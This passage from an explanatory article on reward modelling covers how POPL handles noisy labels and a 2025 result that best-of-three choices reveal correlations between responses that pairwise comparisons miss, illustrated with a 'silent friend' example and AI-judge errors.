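POPL doesn't separate ambiguity from error either. Its proof that each group's best policy will be among the optimal ones assumes noise-free labels. If a judge is careless, a reward function could survive because it agrees with a mistaken label, and it would look like a minority's view.

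#### Asking for the best of three

A later approach keeps a single distribution but lets the scores of different responses be correlated. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal these correlations. For example, if all the responses have the same mean score, people choose each response in a pair half the time, whatever the correlations are. They also prove that having people choose the best of three responses is enough to identify both the means and the correlations, apart from the same kind of shift and rescaling as in Fang and colleagues' proof.

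Suppose a third response to the silent friend prompt, A2, also encourages a visit but in different words. Half the raters favour privacy, and the other half favour a visit but don't care about the wording. Each pair of responses then splits 50–50. If raters choose the best of all three, B gets 50% of the votes and A and A2 get 25% each. If the three scores were unrelated, with the same means and spreads, each response would get a third. Only the three-way vote can reveal that A and A2 appeal to the same people.

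Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report that three-way choices also improved predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets. A developer who uses an AI judge can easily add such questions. But if the judge overlooks the friend's request to be left alone until after her exams, it would overrate A and A2 together, and this shared mistake would look the same as a shared preference for company.
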